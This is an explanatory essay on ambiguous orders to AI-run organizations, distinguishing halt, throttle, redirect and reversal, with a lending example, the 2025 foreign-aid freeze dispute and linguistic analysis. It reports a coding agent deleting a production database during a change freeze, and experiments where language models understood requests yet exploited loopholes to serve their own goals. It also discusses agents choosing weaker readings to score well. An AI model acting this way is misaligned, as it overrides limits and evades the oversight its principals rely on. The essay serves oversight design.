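# Ambiguous orders to AI-run organizations: telling a halt from a throttle, a redirect or a reversal

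## What are the four types of order, and why does it matter which was given?

People who oversee an organization steer it largely by ordering changes to what it already does. They may want to stop an activity, reduce it, move its money and staff to another use, or undo the results of past work. In an ordinary firm, a vague order often does little harm because someone asks what the boss meant before much has happened. AI agents (AI systems that act through software tools as well as producing text) leave less opportunity to ask. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied 695 documented incidents and found that what a person can see, stop or undo when an agent fails depends on how much the agent completes between the times a person takes part.

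A principal is a person or body entitled to give orders to an organization, such as an owner, a board or a commanding officer. An AI-run organization is a firm, agency or military unit in which AI agents make and carry out most decisions. Researchers have begun to build small ones to study. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had teams of agents work as a consultancy and as a software firm across 12 tasks. The teams met business goals better than single agents did but followed the rules of conduct less well, partly because agents working on a narrow piece of a job dropped constraints that applied to the whole job. A board's order is also a constraint on the whole, so agents could plausibly drop it in the same way, though that is an inference from the study's result. Much of the other evidence on how AI agents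 treat orders comes from agents working alone.

Suppose a lender run by AI agents makes 100 small-business loans a day, and has made 600 of them under a policy its board has come to dislike. The board writes, "Pull back on small-business lending." A week later the lender makes 40 such loans a day. It has shifted 45 loans a day to farms, which it books as a separate line of business, and has undone none of the 600. Whether it has obeyed depends on which type of order the board gave.

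### Halt, throttle, redirect, reversal

A **halt** is an order to bring an activity to zero and keep it there until the principal says otherwise. The lender would approve no more small-business loans from the moment the order arrives, or as soon afterwards as it can safely stop, and the 600 old loans would stand. The order is harder to apply to work in progress, such as a half-assessed application or a loan approved but not yet paid out. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes a strict rule in a draft standard for signals to AI agents. A halted agent must issue no further commands and must not treat an unfinished task as a reason to carry on. It may complete only the smallest step needed to leave things in a safe state, and must then report what it has done. The lender would therefore drop the half-assessed application, but a payment already under way between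 two banks may need one more step so that nobody loses track of the money.

The exception for a safe state matters more in some businesses than in others. In process plants, for example, an abrupt stop can cause the release of material it was meant to prevent, so operators have to shut the plant down in a fixed sequence (Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*). The European Union's AI Act requires that certain systems can "come to a halt in a safe state", but Perez notes that the Act does not settle what counts as a safe state.

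A halt lasts "until the principal says otherwise," which also distinguishes it from a pause with a built-in end. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, describes a driver who sees preschoolers approaching and stops an automatic parking system until they have passed, after which the car carries on. Agents under a halt must wait for the principal to release them, even if they think the reason for the halt has gone away.

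A **throttle** is an order to continue an activity at a lower rate or scale. It needs a target and a baseline, the earlier level against which the change is measured. If the lender was making 100 small-business loans a day and the board wanted 50, the baseline would be 100 and the lender would have to get down to 50 by some date, perhaps in steps. Loans already made would stand, and work in progress would go ahead and count toward the new rate. A throttle also requires the organization to continue the activity, so a lender that stopped making small-business loans altogether would have disobeyed.

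With a **redirect**, the principal orders the organization to turn the same resources to a different aim from now on. The lender's agents, capital and computing power would serve farms instead of small businesses. The old loans stand here too, and the changeover takes as long as retooling does. The lender could finish the small-business applications already in hand, drop them or pass them to a competitor. All three are consistent with a redirect, so the principal has to choose. The AI industry also uses the word more loosely. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic lets users of its coding agent Claude Code "redirect its approach" while it works. There the user may be changing only the method and keeping the same task.

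A **reversal** is an order to undo the effects of past actions as far as possible. It is the only one of the four that applies to past actions, and it is usually the slowest to carry out, because borrowers have signed contracts and spent the money. If the lender cannot erase a loan, it may still be able to take a compensating action, which is a new action that offsets the old one, such as selling the loan to another bank. The sale takes the loan off the lender's books but leaves the borrower as much in debt as before, so a reversal may undo only some of a loan's effects.

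Stopping an AI agent does not undo what it has already done, even in small matters. A commentator in Gulf News gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the instruction, just as halting further changes to customer records does not correct the changes already made. Wang and colleagues cite a real case from July 2025, in which a Replit coding agent deleted a founder's production database during a freeze on changes. The freeze was in effect a halt, which the agent broke. The founder learned of the deletion only once it was complete, too late for a second halt to help.

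A reversal does not, strictly, rule out new business, so the lender could undo old loans while making new ones. A board that wants the 600 loans undone almost certainly wants no more like them, but stopping new loans requires a halt as well as a reversal, and the board would do well to write down both orders. Loans still in progress are the easiest to undo because the lender has not yet paid them out.

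### One week of lending, four scores

Three measures describe how well an organization has complied. Latency is the time between the order and the required conduct. Completeness is the share of the required change that the organization has made. Persistence is how long the change lasts without another order.

Latency, persistence and completeness all depend on the type of order. If the board ordered a throttle to 50 loans a day, latency is the time until the lender first got down to 50. If it ordered a halt, latency is still increasing because the lender hasn't stopped lending. Persistence under a halt means that no agent restarts the lending, while under a reversal it means that the lender doesn't quietly reissue the same loans under new contracts. Completeness shows the difference most clearly because we can calculate it from the figures already given.

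| Reading of the board's order | How to compute completeness | The lender's figures | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | fall in the daily rate ÷ old daily rate | (100 − 40) ÷ 100 | 60% |
| Throttle to 50 a day | fall in the daily rate ÷ required fall, capped at 100% | (100 − 40) ÷ (100 − 50) = 120% | 100% |
| Redirect to farms | former capacity now serving farms ÷ all former capacity | 45 ÷ 100 | 45% |
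| Reversal | past loans undone ÷ past loans made | 0 ÷ 600 | 0% |

The lender's conduct is identical in every row, but its score ranges from zero to full marks depending on how the order is classified. An organization that grades itself therefore has a reason to prefer the second row. An outside assessor who cannot determine the type of order has four defensible scores and cannot choose among them from the lending data alone.

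No single formula covers all four orders, although a halt is arithmetically a throttle with a target of zero. Scoring a redirect requires a count of what the resources are doing now, which the small-business lending rate doesn't include. A lender that stopped all small-business lending and left its agents idle would score 100% on a halt and 0% on a redirect. A reversal concerns a stock of past loans, while the other three orders concern a daily flow. A lender that unwound all 600 past loans but kept making 100 new ones a day would score 100% on the reversal and 0% on the halt.

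Even the halt and the throttle, which share the same arithmetic, differ on partial credit. In his experiments, Munirathinam counts an agent as stopped only if it issues no further commands. By that standard, a lender still making 40 loans a day has failed to halt, and a score of 60% gives it too much credit. An agent that makes half the cut required by a throttle, however, may well deserve half credit.

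The scores also depend on details that the board left out of its order. It named no target, so the 50 is an assumption. If it had meant 20 loans a day, the lender would score 60 ÷ 80, or 75%, as a throttle. Farm loans are booked separately, but many farms are small businesses. If the board counts them as such, the lender still makes 85 small-business loans a day and its score as a halt drops from 60% to 15%. For the redirect, an assessor might prefer to divide by the 60 loans a day that the lender gave up, which yields 75%. The table divides by 100 because a redirect covers all of the resources, including those that the lender chose not to release.

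The cap on the throttle also hides that the lender cut 10 loans a day more than the order required. Since a throttle is also an order to continue, the extra cut could count as a fault. Overshooting happens in practice, even when an order's wording is clear enough. Perez recounts that in June 2026 the United States government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

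### A working scheme

The division into halt, throttle, redirect and reversal is a working scheme, not an established standard, though its parts all appear in scattered sources. Under the heading of interruptibility, Casper and colleagues include a "containment ladder" from IBM that starts with limits on how often an agent may use its tools and ends with a kill switch. They also include redirecting agents mid-task and a proposal from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI for mandatory "undo" mechanisms, on the ground that stopping an agent is insufficient if nobody can reverse its impact.

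Other authors classify interventions differently. Herrmann sorts them by how much mental effort they demand of the user, from stopping and resuming, through taking over the controls, to changing the thresholds or rules that the system applies. The automated system always takes over again afterwards, so his scheme has no category for an indefinite halt. Munirathinam's standard includes a halt, a throttle, a refusal of access and a warning, but nothing for redirecting an agent or undoing its work.

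The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would have the Secretary of Homeland Security consider requiring large AI companies to be able to throttle a system, disable one of its capabilities, suspend it, shut it down, or move the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. Most of these are throttles and halts of varying breadth. Returning to an earlier version restores the software but doesn't undo what the software did in the world, so it only resembles a reversal. Perez surveyed forty instruments of AI governance and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven, none of which fully specifies what to preserve or when operation may resume. Principals therefore have no official vocabulary to use for these orders.

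Practical interest in 2026 has centered on the halt, and on testing whether agents obey it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes companies experimenting with layers of defense, since a strong AI system runs across many computers and can't be shut off at a single point. California's governor issued an executive order on September 18 that seeks recommendations on emergency shutdown mechanisms, with ongoing outside verification that they work, according to Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained*. Similarly, the House bill requires a company that receives an emergency order to confirm that it has carried the order out, and the Secretary must then verify this by audit, inspection or other forensic review.

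Proposals for drills are more detailed. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organization tells its agents to stop and then checks that they have lost access to every system and are inactive. The drill has to include agents working as a team, because testing them one at a time can miss what they do together. Tsipursky's *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command* proposes that an employee give an agent several harmless simulated changes to make, including a pending notice to a vendor and a queued account update, and withdraw permission halfway through. Someone independent would then check whether the queued actions stopped and whether tasks the agent had delegated also ended. This would be a good test of how a halt affects work in progress, but both articles are opinion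 pieces and report no results. The lender could also pass every such drill and still misread "pull back", because the drills begin with an order whose type is clear.

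## How can an organization score well by choosing a weaker reading?

If the lender's own agents decide which type of order "pull back on small-business lending" was, they also decide which of its four scores goes into the report.

An organization can do this without making a false statement. Suppose the board issues an order that fits several types, and the agents treat it as a throttle. They measure compliance as they would for a throttle and report that they have made the full cut. The figures are accurate, and an audit of the loan book would confirm them. Any mistake lies in how the agents classified the order before they measured anything, and the board cannot detect it from a report that contains only a score.

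### Choosing the type also means choosing the settings

If the board meant a throttle, its order left out the target, the baseline and the date. If the agents fill those gaps themselves, they can count any reduction as compliance. A lender that goes from 100 loans a day to 99 has made 100% of the required cut if it sets the target at 99. It may not have to cut anything if it chooses a high enough baseline. If it made 130 loans a day during a busy December, 100 a day is already a 23% reduction from that level, so the agents could report a cut on the day the order arrives.

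The other types have gaps too. Even under a halt, somebody has to decide whether farm loans count as small-business loans. A redirect needs a changeover date, and under a reversal the organization itself usually judges what it can undo. Naming the type therefore solves only part of the problem. If a board writes only "throttle small-business lending," the organization can comply by making one fewer loan a day.

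### Why the types don't form a ladder

The four types can't be ranked from mild to strict, with a throttle at the bottom and a reversal at the top, because one type sometimes forbids what another requires. A weaker reading therefore can't be defined as any lower type. Suppose the board wants to halt all dealings with small-business borrowers while it investigates possible fraud. Under Munirathinam's strict rule for halts, the agents could then do almost nothing. To reverse the 600 old loans, however, they would have to contact borrowers, negotiate with other banks and move money. Agents that mistook the halt for a reversal would do a lot of work, all of it forbidden, and might disturb the evidence. A throttle also conflicts with a halt, since it requires the lender to keep lending.

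A weaker reading is better defined as one that requires less change in conduct. One rough way to measure that change is to count the decisions the order would affect. Over 30 days, a halt on new loans would make our lender withhold 3,000 loans, while a reversal would make it undo 600, so the reversal is the weaker reading. A second lender makes only 5 loans a day but has 4,000 old ones on its books. Over the same period, a halt would make it withhold 150 loans, while a reversal would make it undo 4,000, so for this lender the halt is weaker.

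The count is crude because it depends on the choice of 30 days, and because undoing a loan is probably much harder than declining to make one, so an assessor would want to weight the two differently. The assessor also needs to know what the organization would have done without the order. A lender that already planned to leave the small-business market next month would change very little under a halt. The lender knows its own plans best, but it has a reason to slant what it tells the assessor about them.

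### Honest error, motivated reading and evasion

An organization can end up with the weaker reading for different reasons. In an honest error, the agents tried to work out what the board meant and got it wrong. In a motivated reading, their other goals biased their judgment, though they may never have knowingly rejected the board's meaning. In deliberate evasion, they understood what the board meant and acted on a different reading anyway. The lending data would look the same in every case, so telling them apart requires other evidence.

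Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, ran experiments that separate some of these explanations. In one, they told a language model to keep as many of its objects as possible but also to comply with a user, who then asked for "some" of them. Handing over one object satisfies the word "some" but is almost certainly not what the user wanted. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, gave away one object in 318 of 480 trials. When asked separately whether such a user wanted one object or more than one, it answered correctly every time, so misunderstanding the request doesn't explain its behavior.

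Another experiment used a card game with scoring rules like "A and B or C", whose conditions can be grouped in two ways. For each rule, the researchers made a second version with the payouts swapped. A model that always grouped the conditions the same way would gain on one version and lose on the other, averaging 50 out of 100, while a model that switched groupings to suit the payout would score above 50. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest among the commercial models but was far from 100. On cards where both groupings gave the same, less profitable answer, the larger models nearly always gave that answer, so they weren't simply choosing the higher payout.

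A version about tax law shows why it is important to check what a model thinks the other party wants. Many models chose the reading that lowered the tax bill, as a loophole-seeker would. When Choi and colleagues asked what the government would prefer, several of the same models usually answered that it would prefer the lower payment, and some reasoned that high rates reduce revenue. That belief is strange, but a model that holds it isn't defying the government by paying less.

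The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the researchers deliberately gave them conflicting goals. The models had no later turn for feedback, and their written reasoning may not reflect how they reached their answers. Several models, including most of those trained to reason at length, never exploited the word "some". The experiments show that a model can understand a request and still act on a convenient reading of it, but not that AI agents usually do so.

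The models that exploited "some" did so whether the object was a paper clip or a sports car. In another set of stories, Choi and colleagues found no consistent difference between requests from a boss, a coworker and a subordinate, although earlier research had found that people's use of loopholes depends on who is asking. A board therefore shouldn't count on its rank to get a more generous reading.

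An assessor could adapt these checks to the lender, as follows.

| Check | Honest error | Motivated reading | Deliberate evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask agents with no stake in the outcome what the board meant | They often make the same mistake | They tend to get it right | They tend to get it right |
| Give similar orders for which the weaker reading is the costly one | The agents read them as before | The agents switch readings | The agents switch readings |
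| Examine records made before the agents acted | They show an attempt to find the meaning | They give reasons only for the convenient reading | They show the intended meaning and a decision to avoid it |

The first two checks can rule out an honest error, but they can't distinguish motive from evasion. Only the records can, and for AI agents those records are mostly the same written reasoning, which may not faithfully reflect how the agents reached their decisions.

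### Testing for one-sided readings

An assessor who can't run experiments may still have past orders to examine. Suppose the board gave the lender 14 ambiguous orders in a year, each with a weaker and a stronger reading, and the lender took the weaker one 12 times. If it had been equally likely to take either reading each time, how often would a record this lopsided occur by chance?

There are 2^14, or 16,384, equally likely sequences of 14 readings. Of these, 91 have exactly 12 weaker readings, 14 have exactly 13, and one has all 14. The chance of at least 12 weaker readings is therefore (91 + 14 + 1) ÷ 16,384, or about 0.65%.

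That looks damning, but it depends on the even odds, and an honest organization might well favor the weaker reading. Principals probably adjust activities more often than they shut them down, and someone who wants lending to stop altogether is more likely to write "stop" than "pull back". An organization might also reasonably start with the less drastic reading when it can easily go further later. The result is very sensitive to this assumption:

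| Chance that an honest organization takes the weaker reading | Chance of at least 12 in 14 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.65% |
| 60% | 4% |
| 70% | 16% |
| 80% | 45% |

The calculation also treats the 14 readings as independent. If every order went through the same AI model with the same standing instructions, a single default setting could have produced all 14 readings, and the assessor would have something closer to one observation than 14. Selection can also mislead. An assessor who learns of orders through complaints will mostly hear about the ones the lender took too weakly. An assessor who checks 1,000 honest organizations, all with even odds, should expect six or seven of them to have a record like this.

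Asking the board what it meant each time and counting only the mistakes doesn't solve the problem, because honest mistakes can also all fall on one side. If 80% of ambiguous orders call for the weaker reading, an honest agent that always picks the more likely meaning will be wrong 20% of the time, and every mistake will be a reading that is too weak.

A better approach is to replace the 50% with a figure measured by giving the same 14 orders to people or agents with nothing at stake. If they take the weaker reading in 10 cases, the lender's 12 is unremarkable. The swapped payouts also help. A lender that takes the weaker reading in 12 of 14 cases when it is profitable and 11 of 14 when it is costly has a habit of doing so, which may still be a problem. If the second figure were 3 of 14, self-interest would be a much more likely explanation.

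### How officials handle presidents' orders

Governments have had this problem since long before AI agents existed. In *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy*, Morton Halperin, who served in three presidential administrations, describes how the priorities of rival parts of the U.S. government influence how officials implement foreign policy as well as how they formulate it. On this view, agencies are already competing when an order arrives. Officials may carry it out as the president meant it, reinterpret it to suit their own agency, or maneuver around it.

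He also points out that a decision that looks coordinated may be a shaky compromise between rivals. If half of the lender's board wanted to end small-business lending and the other half wanted to trim it, they might all have voted for "pull back" because it could mean either. The agents could then be accused of misreading an intention that the board never had.

Gelb and Halperin, in *The Bureaucrat's Ten Commandments*, add that officials who don't know the president's views will use their own. This requires no disobedience. Gelb and Halperin also recount that before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, nobody told the invasion's leaders to retreat to the hills if the landing failed, because the CIA had promised them American intervention. President Kennedy had ruled out sending American forces, so the people carrying out the policy were planning around a different version of it from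 his.

### The foreign-aid freeze

A 2025 dispute over U.S. foreign aid is a large-scale example of reclassification, and both sides' arguments are on record. On January 20, President Trump ordered a pause in foreign development assistance while agencies reviewed every program. Within weeks, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the State Department had suspended more than 7,000 awards and terminated more than 700, and the U.S. Agency for International Development (USAID) had suspended thousands and terminated almost 500. Organizations that depended on the money sued, and on February 13 Judge Amir Ali issued a temporary restraining order.

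The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2025) of February 20 quotes the earlier order's terms. The agencies could not enforce or give effect to the directives behind the freeze, whether by withholding funds or by acting on suspensions and terminations of existing awards. But Ali added an exception that let them enforce the terms of particular contracts and grants.

One could read this as a halt, requiring the agencies to stop applying the blanket directive, or as a reversal, requiring them to undo its effects by restoring the awards and releasing the money. The exception made the narrower reading easier to defend.

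Five days later the agencies reported on their compliance. The U.S. Department of State's *Status Report Regarding Temporary Restraining Order Compliance* (2025) stated that the awards' own terms, express or implied, allowed "at least substantially all" of USAID's suspensions, terminations and stop-work orders. The department had found about 70 contracts and 6,824 grants of its own whose terms might not expressly authorize a suspension, but it believed it had other legal authority to suspend or terminate them. Nearly everything frozen could therefore stay frozen on new grounds. If compliance was measured by the share of actions with a legal basis, the agencies scored very well.

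The plaintiffs measured compliance by whether the money was moving. AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition's *Plaintiffs' Emergency Motion to Enforce Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) called the new justification a pretext and argued that nobody could have reviewed thousands of agreements one by one in five days. A USAID contracting officer swore that she had seen no evidence of a thorough case-by-case analysis. After the court's order, a State Department grants officer told one recipient that its suspension "remains in effect". The plaintiffs asked Ali to make the agencies rescind every suspension, stop-work order and termination issued since January 19, which would have been a clear reversal.

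The government had serious arguments too. The order did contain the exception, and the U.S. Department of State told the court how it understood its obligations and asked for a modification if that understanding was wrong. The Department of Justice's *Reply in Support of Application to Vacate the Order* (2025) later argued that the restraining order permitted individual terminations and set no payment dates. It also pointed out that the agencies' reviews had kept more than 500 USAID awards, worth up to $57 billion, and about 2,700 State Department awards.

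In his February 20 ruling, Judge Ali of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted part of each side's case. He agreed that the agencies could act on individual awards after a good-faith assessment, under any legal authority they had, but said they could not keep the blanket suspension going while they looked for a "post-hoc rationalization" for it. He ordered them to end it immediately and declined to hold them in contempt.

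The government asked for clarification again. Ali answered on February 22 (FindLaw, *AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition v. United States Department of State*) that a termination could stand if it had a wholly independent legal basis and justification, but not if it stemmed from the general directive, even if officials later found a contract clause to support it. He described this as the line between good faith and pretext. He also wrote that his order was meant to restore the situation that existed before the freeze, which settles much of the doubt about whether it applied to past actions.

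At a hearing on February 25, the government's lawyer agreed that the agencies could not act on suspensions and terminations issued before February 13, but when asked, he could not say what they had done to release the money. Ali then ordered them to pay for all work completed before February 13, nearly $2 billion, by the end of the next day. In its *Application to Vacate the Order Issued by the United States District Court*, the Department of Justice told the Supreme Court that the new order "moved all the goalposts". It argued that the deadline left no time to check whether the bills were legitimate, and that such contract claims belonged in a different court.

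The Supreme Court denied the application on March 5, with four justices dissenting. Its order, reproduced in SCOTUSblog's *Department of State v. AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition* (2025), told Ali to "clarify what obligations the Government must fulfill" to comply, with due regard for what was feasible. By then the payment deadline had passed, and the government did not dispute that it had to follow the original restraining order. The justices were therefore asking Ali to supply missing details, such as which payments were due and by when, and did not endorse the agencies' earlier reading.

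Meanwhile the agencies had finished what they called individual reviews of more than 13,000 awards and terminated roughly three-quarters of them. In his March 10 opinion for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Ali called the challenge to these later reviews "a closer call" and found that the plaintiffs had not met their burden. According to AVAC's *Court Decision Reinforces Constitutional Principles, But Does Not Relieve Humanitarian Crisis* (2025), a statement by one of the plaintiffs, he ordered the administration to spend the money Congress had appropriated but did not order the restoration the plaintiffs had sought. The agencies ended up with cuts close in scale to the freeze, using a method the court was less willing to block.

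It is hard to say which kind of misreading this was, if it was one. The speed and the near-uniform results suggest motive. So does an internal State Department email of February 18, cited in the March opinion, which described a 15-day pause on all $15.9 billion of the department's grants. But Ali agreed with part of the agencies' reading, and they had disclosed it to the court, so concealment is easier to rule out than motive. Midpage's *AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition v. United States Department of State* (2025), a case summary, also cites a precedent under which a claim of pretext requires a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior.

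The agencies also answered to a president who had given a conflicting order, much as the models in the loophole experiments had a goal that conflicted with the user's request. A lender with one board may not face such a conflict unless its standing instructions to maximize profit create one.

To settle disputes about compliance, Ali asked the parties to name officials who could testify from personal knowledge about the agencies' directives and payments. The Department of Justice objected to inquiries into senior officials' motives, and the plaintiffs had already asked to question the Secretary of State under oath. An AI-run lender could make a similar inquiry much more easily if its agents recorded what they thought the board meant, and why, before calculating how any reading would score.

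## Why do ordinary words leave the order type open?

A record of what the agents thought the board meant would help settle a dispute, but a clearer order might have prevented it. Replacing "pull back" with another everyday phrase wouldn't have helped much, because most such phrases can express at least two of the four types of order, and one added sentence is enough to give the phrase either meaning. In these invented examples, the lender's board is speaking.

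| Order | With one added sentence | With a different one |
|---|---|---|
| "Stop small-business lending." | "Our license expires tonight." (halt) | "Those agents start on farm loans tomorrow." (redirect) |
| "Pause small-business lending." | "Restart when we tell you." (halt) | "Take an hour's break after every ten loans." (throttle) |
| "Hold small-business lending." | "Nothing goes out during the audit." (halt) | "Fifty loans a day is the right level." (throttle) |
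| "Stand down the small-business team." | "Nobody works until the fraud inquiry ends." (halt) | "Farm lending needs the staff." (redirect) |
| "Wind down small-business lending." | "We leave this market in December." (halt) | "Sell the loans we already hold." (reversal) |
| "Pull back on small-business lending." | "Fifty loans a day is plenty." (throttle) | "Cancel the loans we made last month." (reversal) |
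| "Roll back small-business lending." | "Return to last year's 50 loans a day." (throttle) | "Unwind every loan made under the new policy." (reversal) |

American officials have argued in public over one of these phrases, "stand down." During the 2012 attack on the U.S. diplomatic mission in Benghazi, Libya, Lt. Col. S.E. Gibson wanted to take his four-member Army special forces team there from Tripoli, but his superiors told him to stay. The Washington Times (2013) reported that Greg Hicks, the ambassador's deputy, later told Congress this was an order to stand down, meaning that the team was not to go to Benghazi. Gibson denied receiving any such order. According to Associated Press' *Former US commander in Libya disputes diplomat* (2013), he said his commanders had told him to defend Americans in Tripoli against further attacks and to help survivors arriving from Benghazi. In later testimony,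 which WTOP quotes, he said the order "was not, 'Hey, time for everybody to go to bed.'" Republican investigators then clashed over whether his superiors had, in effect, told the team to stand down, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution.

Hicks and Gibson agreed that the team had stayed in Tripoli. Hicks was thinking of the flight to Benghazi, which the order halted, while Gibson was thinking of everything his team might do that night, and on that view the order was a redirect. "Stand down" fits both accounts because it doesn't specify which activity has to end.

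### Five missing details

The activity is one of five details that these phrases tend to leave out. Each gap makes it easy to confuse two particular types.

| Missing detail | Two ways to fill the gap | Types confused |
|---|---|---|
| Activity covered | All of the agents' work, or only their small-business loans | Halt and redirect |
| Level to reach | Zero, or some lower number | Halt and throttle |
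| Work in progress | Leave approved loans alone, or cancel them | Halt and reversal |
| Start and duration | One open-ended stop, or repeated short ones | Halt and throttle |
| Past actions | Only new loans, or old ones too | Throttle and reversal |

The third row is less obvious than the others. If the lender has approved a loan but not paid it out, withdrawing the offer may look to the board like not lending. The borrower, who may already have ordered equipment, would call it breaking a promise. An agent told to "stop" could reasonably think it has no authority to withdraw the offer.

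A halt can reduce lending by as much as a throttle, depending on how long it lasts. If the lender stops for 15 days of a 30-day month and makes 100 loans on each of the other days, it makes 1,500 loans, as many as if it had made 50 a day all month. Agents ordered to "pause small-business lending" could do this every month and report a pause each time.

Even if each gap could be filled in only two ways, the board's order would have 2^5, or 32, versions. Naming the type eliminates many of them but not all, so data fields for the missing details would be useful in an order that machines have to read. Leaving out such a detail can be dangerous even in a short, specialized instruction. For example, the cockpit warning "Adjust vertical speed" didn't tell pilots which way to adjust it.

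### Verbs of stopping

Part of the trouble comes from what verbs like "stop" mean. "China has stopped stockpiling metals", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011), takes for granted that China used to stockpile them. So does "China hasn't stopped stockpiling metals." Linguists call this background assumption a presupposition, and they disagree about where it comes from. Roberts and Simons (2023), in *Preconditions and Projection*, argue that it comes from pragmatic reasoning and isn't part of the verb's meaning. Experiments reported in *More experimental evidence on the triggering problem for presuppositions* (Bade 2024) suggest that people tend to treat the earlier state as background and the resulting state as the speaker's claim.

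On either account, "stop lending" conveys only that lending is happening now and should not be happening afterward. The verb doesn't specify what the agents should do instead. Agents that sit idle have stopped, and so have agents that moved to farm loans within the hour.

The presupposition also helps an evasive organization avoid an order. If the board writes "stop lending to shell companies" and the lender's records list no borrower under that label, the agents can reply that there is nothing to stop. The records may list none because the agents classified borrowers narrowly. "Make no loans to shell companies" is a better order because it doesn't presuppose that such lending exists, so the agents can't dismiss it that way, though they could still dispute what a shell company is.

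Choosing the verb carefully helps a little. Palmer's *Lexical aspect in English* compared such verbs in a collection of British speech and writing, and found that "stop" marks an end at any point, whereas "finish" implies completion. Workers who stopped at midday might have gone on strike, while those who finished then had reached the normal end of their work. "Finish your small-business lending" would therefore suggest that applications already in progress should go ahead. "Cease" adds finality, so a patient who has ceased breathing has presumably died, while doctors may revive one who has stopped breathing.

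Palmer warns that these features are not clearly defined, and he supports his account of "cease" with only a few examples. Freed (1979), in *A Detailed Characterization of Aspectualizers*, observes that "stop", "quit" and "cease" can seem synonymous in some contexts, and Nagy puts all three in one group, separate from "finish", "end" and "complete". If a board wrote "cease" to make a halt permanent, its agents might not read the word that way.

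### What an imperative commits its hearer to

"Pull back" is an imperative, and theorists disagree about what imperatives mean. Charlow's *The Meaning of Imperatives* reviews the main proposals. The philosopher David Lewis suggested that "eat your vegetables" amounts to "I command that you eat your vegetables". This works poorly for "Get well soon!" or "Go ahead, take the day off", which are imperatives but not commands. Other theorists equate the imperative with "you must eat your vegetables", which explains why it sounds contradictory to tell someone to shut the door and add that they may leave it open. On Paul Portner's account, an imperative adds an action to a "to-do list" that constrains the hearer's plans. Fine (2018), in *Compliance and Command I*, defines an imperative's meaning by the actions that comply with or contravene it.

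These theories differ on what turns "you pull back on small-business lending" into a demand. They explain little about how far the lender should pull back, because they take that part of the sentence as given. The order type depends on that part, so settling the dispute would not help the lender identify which type of order it received.

The dispute matters more when it's unclear whether the board has given an order at all. "Go ahead and wind down the small-business book" could be a command or a permission. A permission is weaker than any of the four types of order, because the lender can do nothing without disobeying. A board can also give an order without using an imperative. *The Pragmatics of Indirect Commands in Collaborative Discourse (2017)* examines commands given as remarks about where something is. It notes a continuing debate over whether an imperative's force is part of its meaning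 or something hearers infer from context. If a director remarks that "the small-business book is too big", the agents have to work out whether that is an order and, if so, which type.

The choice of theory can also change the score for conditional orders. Suppose the board writes, "If defaults pass 5%, halt lending," and defaults stay at 3%. On one view the lender has complied, since it never let lending continue while defaults were above 5%. Peter Vranas, whose work Charlow discusses, would count the lender as complying only if defaults passed 5% and it then halted, and as disobeying only if they passed 5% and it kept lending. Here it has done neither. Suppose the board gives ten such orders, the condition arises for two of them, and the lender obeys one of those. Its compliance rate is nine out of ten on the first view and one out of two on Vranas's.

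Vranas's count is better for an assessor because it gives no credit for orders that never took effect. Charlow objects to Vranas's test of consistency, which treats "if Billy falls in, throw him a life preserver" and "if Billy falls in, do not throw him a life preserver" as consistent because nobody violates either while Billy stays out of the water. Charlow thinks they plainly conflict, and a board would surely want its agents to point out such a conflict before defaults rose. An assessor can use Vranas's count without accepting that test.

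### Keeping a condition and achieving one

Research on automated compliance checking offers a more useful vocabulary for what an order requires. Governatori (2014), in *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes*, describes a program that checks a company's procedures against formal versions of the rules it must follow. He separates maintenance obligations, which require a condition to be true the whole time they are in force, from achievement obligations, which require it to become true at least once in that time. His examples come from an Australian telecommunications code. A company has an achievement obligation to acknowledge an emailed complaint within two working days. It also has a maintenance obligation, which resembles a halt with a built-in end, to take no credit action over a disputed sum while the complaint is unresolved.

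Governatori's version of the code's complaint-handling rules contains 90 distinct achievement obligations, which require doing something by a deadline, and only 11 maintenance obligations, which require keeping something true. These counts come from a single section of one code.

*Business Process Full Compliance with Respect to a Set of Conditional Obligation (2020)* and *Proving Regulatory Compliance (2021)* describe an obligation by its type, its requirement, the trigger that brings it into force and its deadline. For the lender, the requirement would specify the activity and the level, the trigger would set the start, and the deadline would set the end. The four order types can then be restated as follows, where r is the number of new small-business loans per day, s is how many of the 600 old loans still stand, and f is the share of the original capacity now serving farms.

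| Order type | Condition | When it must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | r = 0 | Every day until release |
| Throttle to 50 a day | r ≤ 50 | Every day until release |
| Reversal | s = 0 | At least once by the deadline |
| Redirect to farms | f = 100% | By the changeover date, and every day after it |

The restatement shows how an organization can choose a weaker reading of an order without changing its type. Suppose that on June 1 the board writes, "Get small-business lending down to 50 a day by June 30." The lender makes 100 loans a day through June 29, makes 50 on June 30, and goes back to 100 in July. If the order was an achievement obligation, the lender has met it in full. It withheld 50 loans, whereas a throttle kept for all of June would have withheld 1,500.

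Governatori also recognizes "preemptive" obligations, which an organization can fulfill before they take effect. If the order is read that way, a holiday in May with only 50 loans would satisfy it, even though the board hadn't written it yet.

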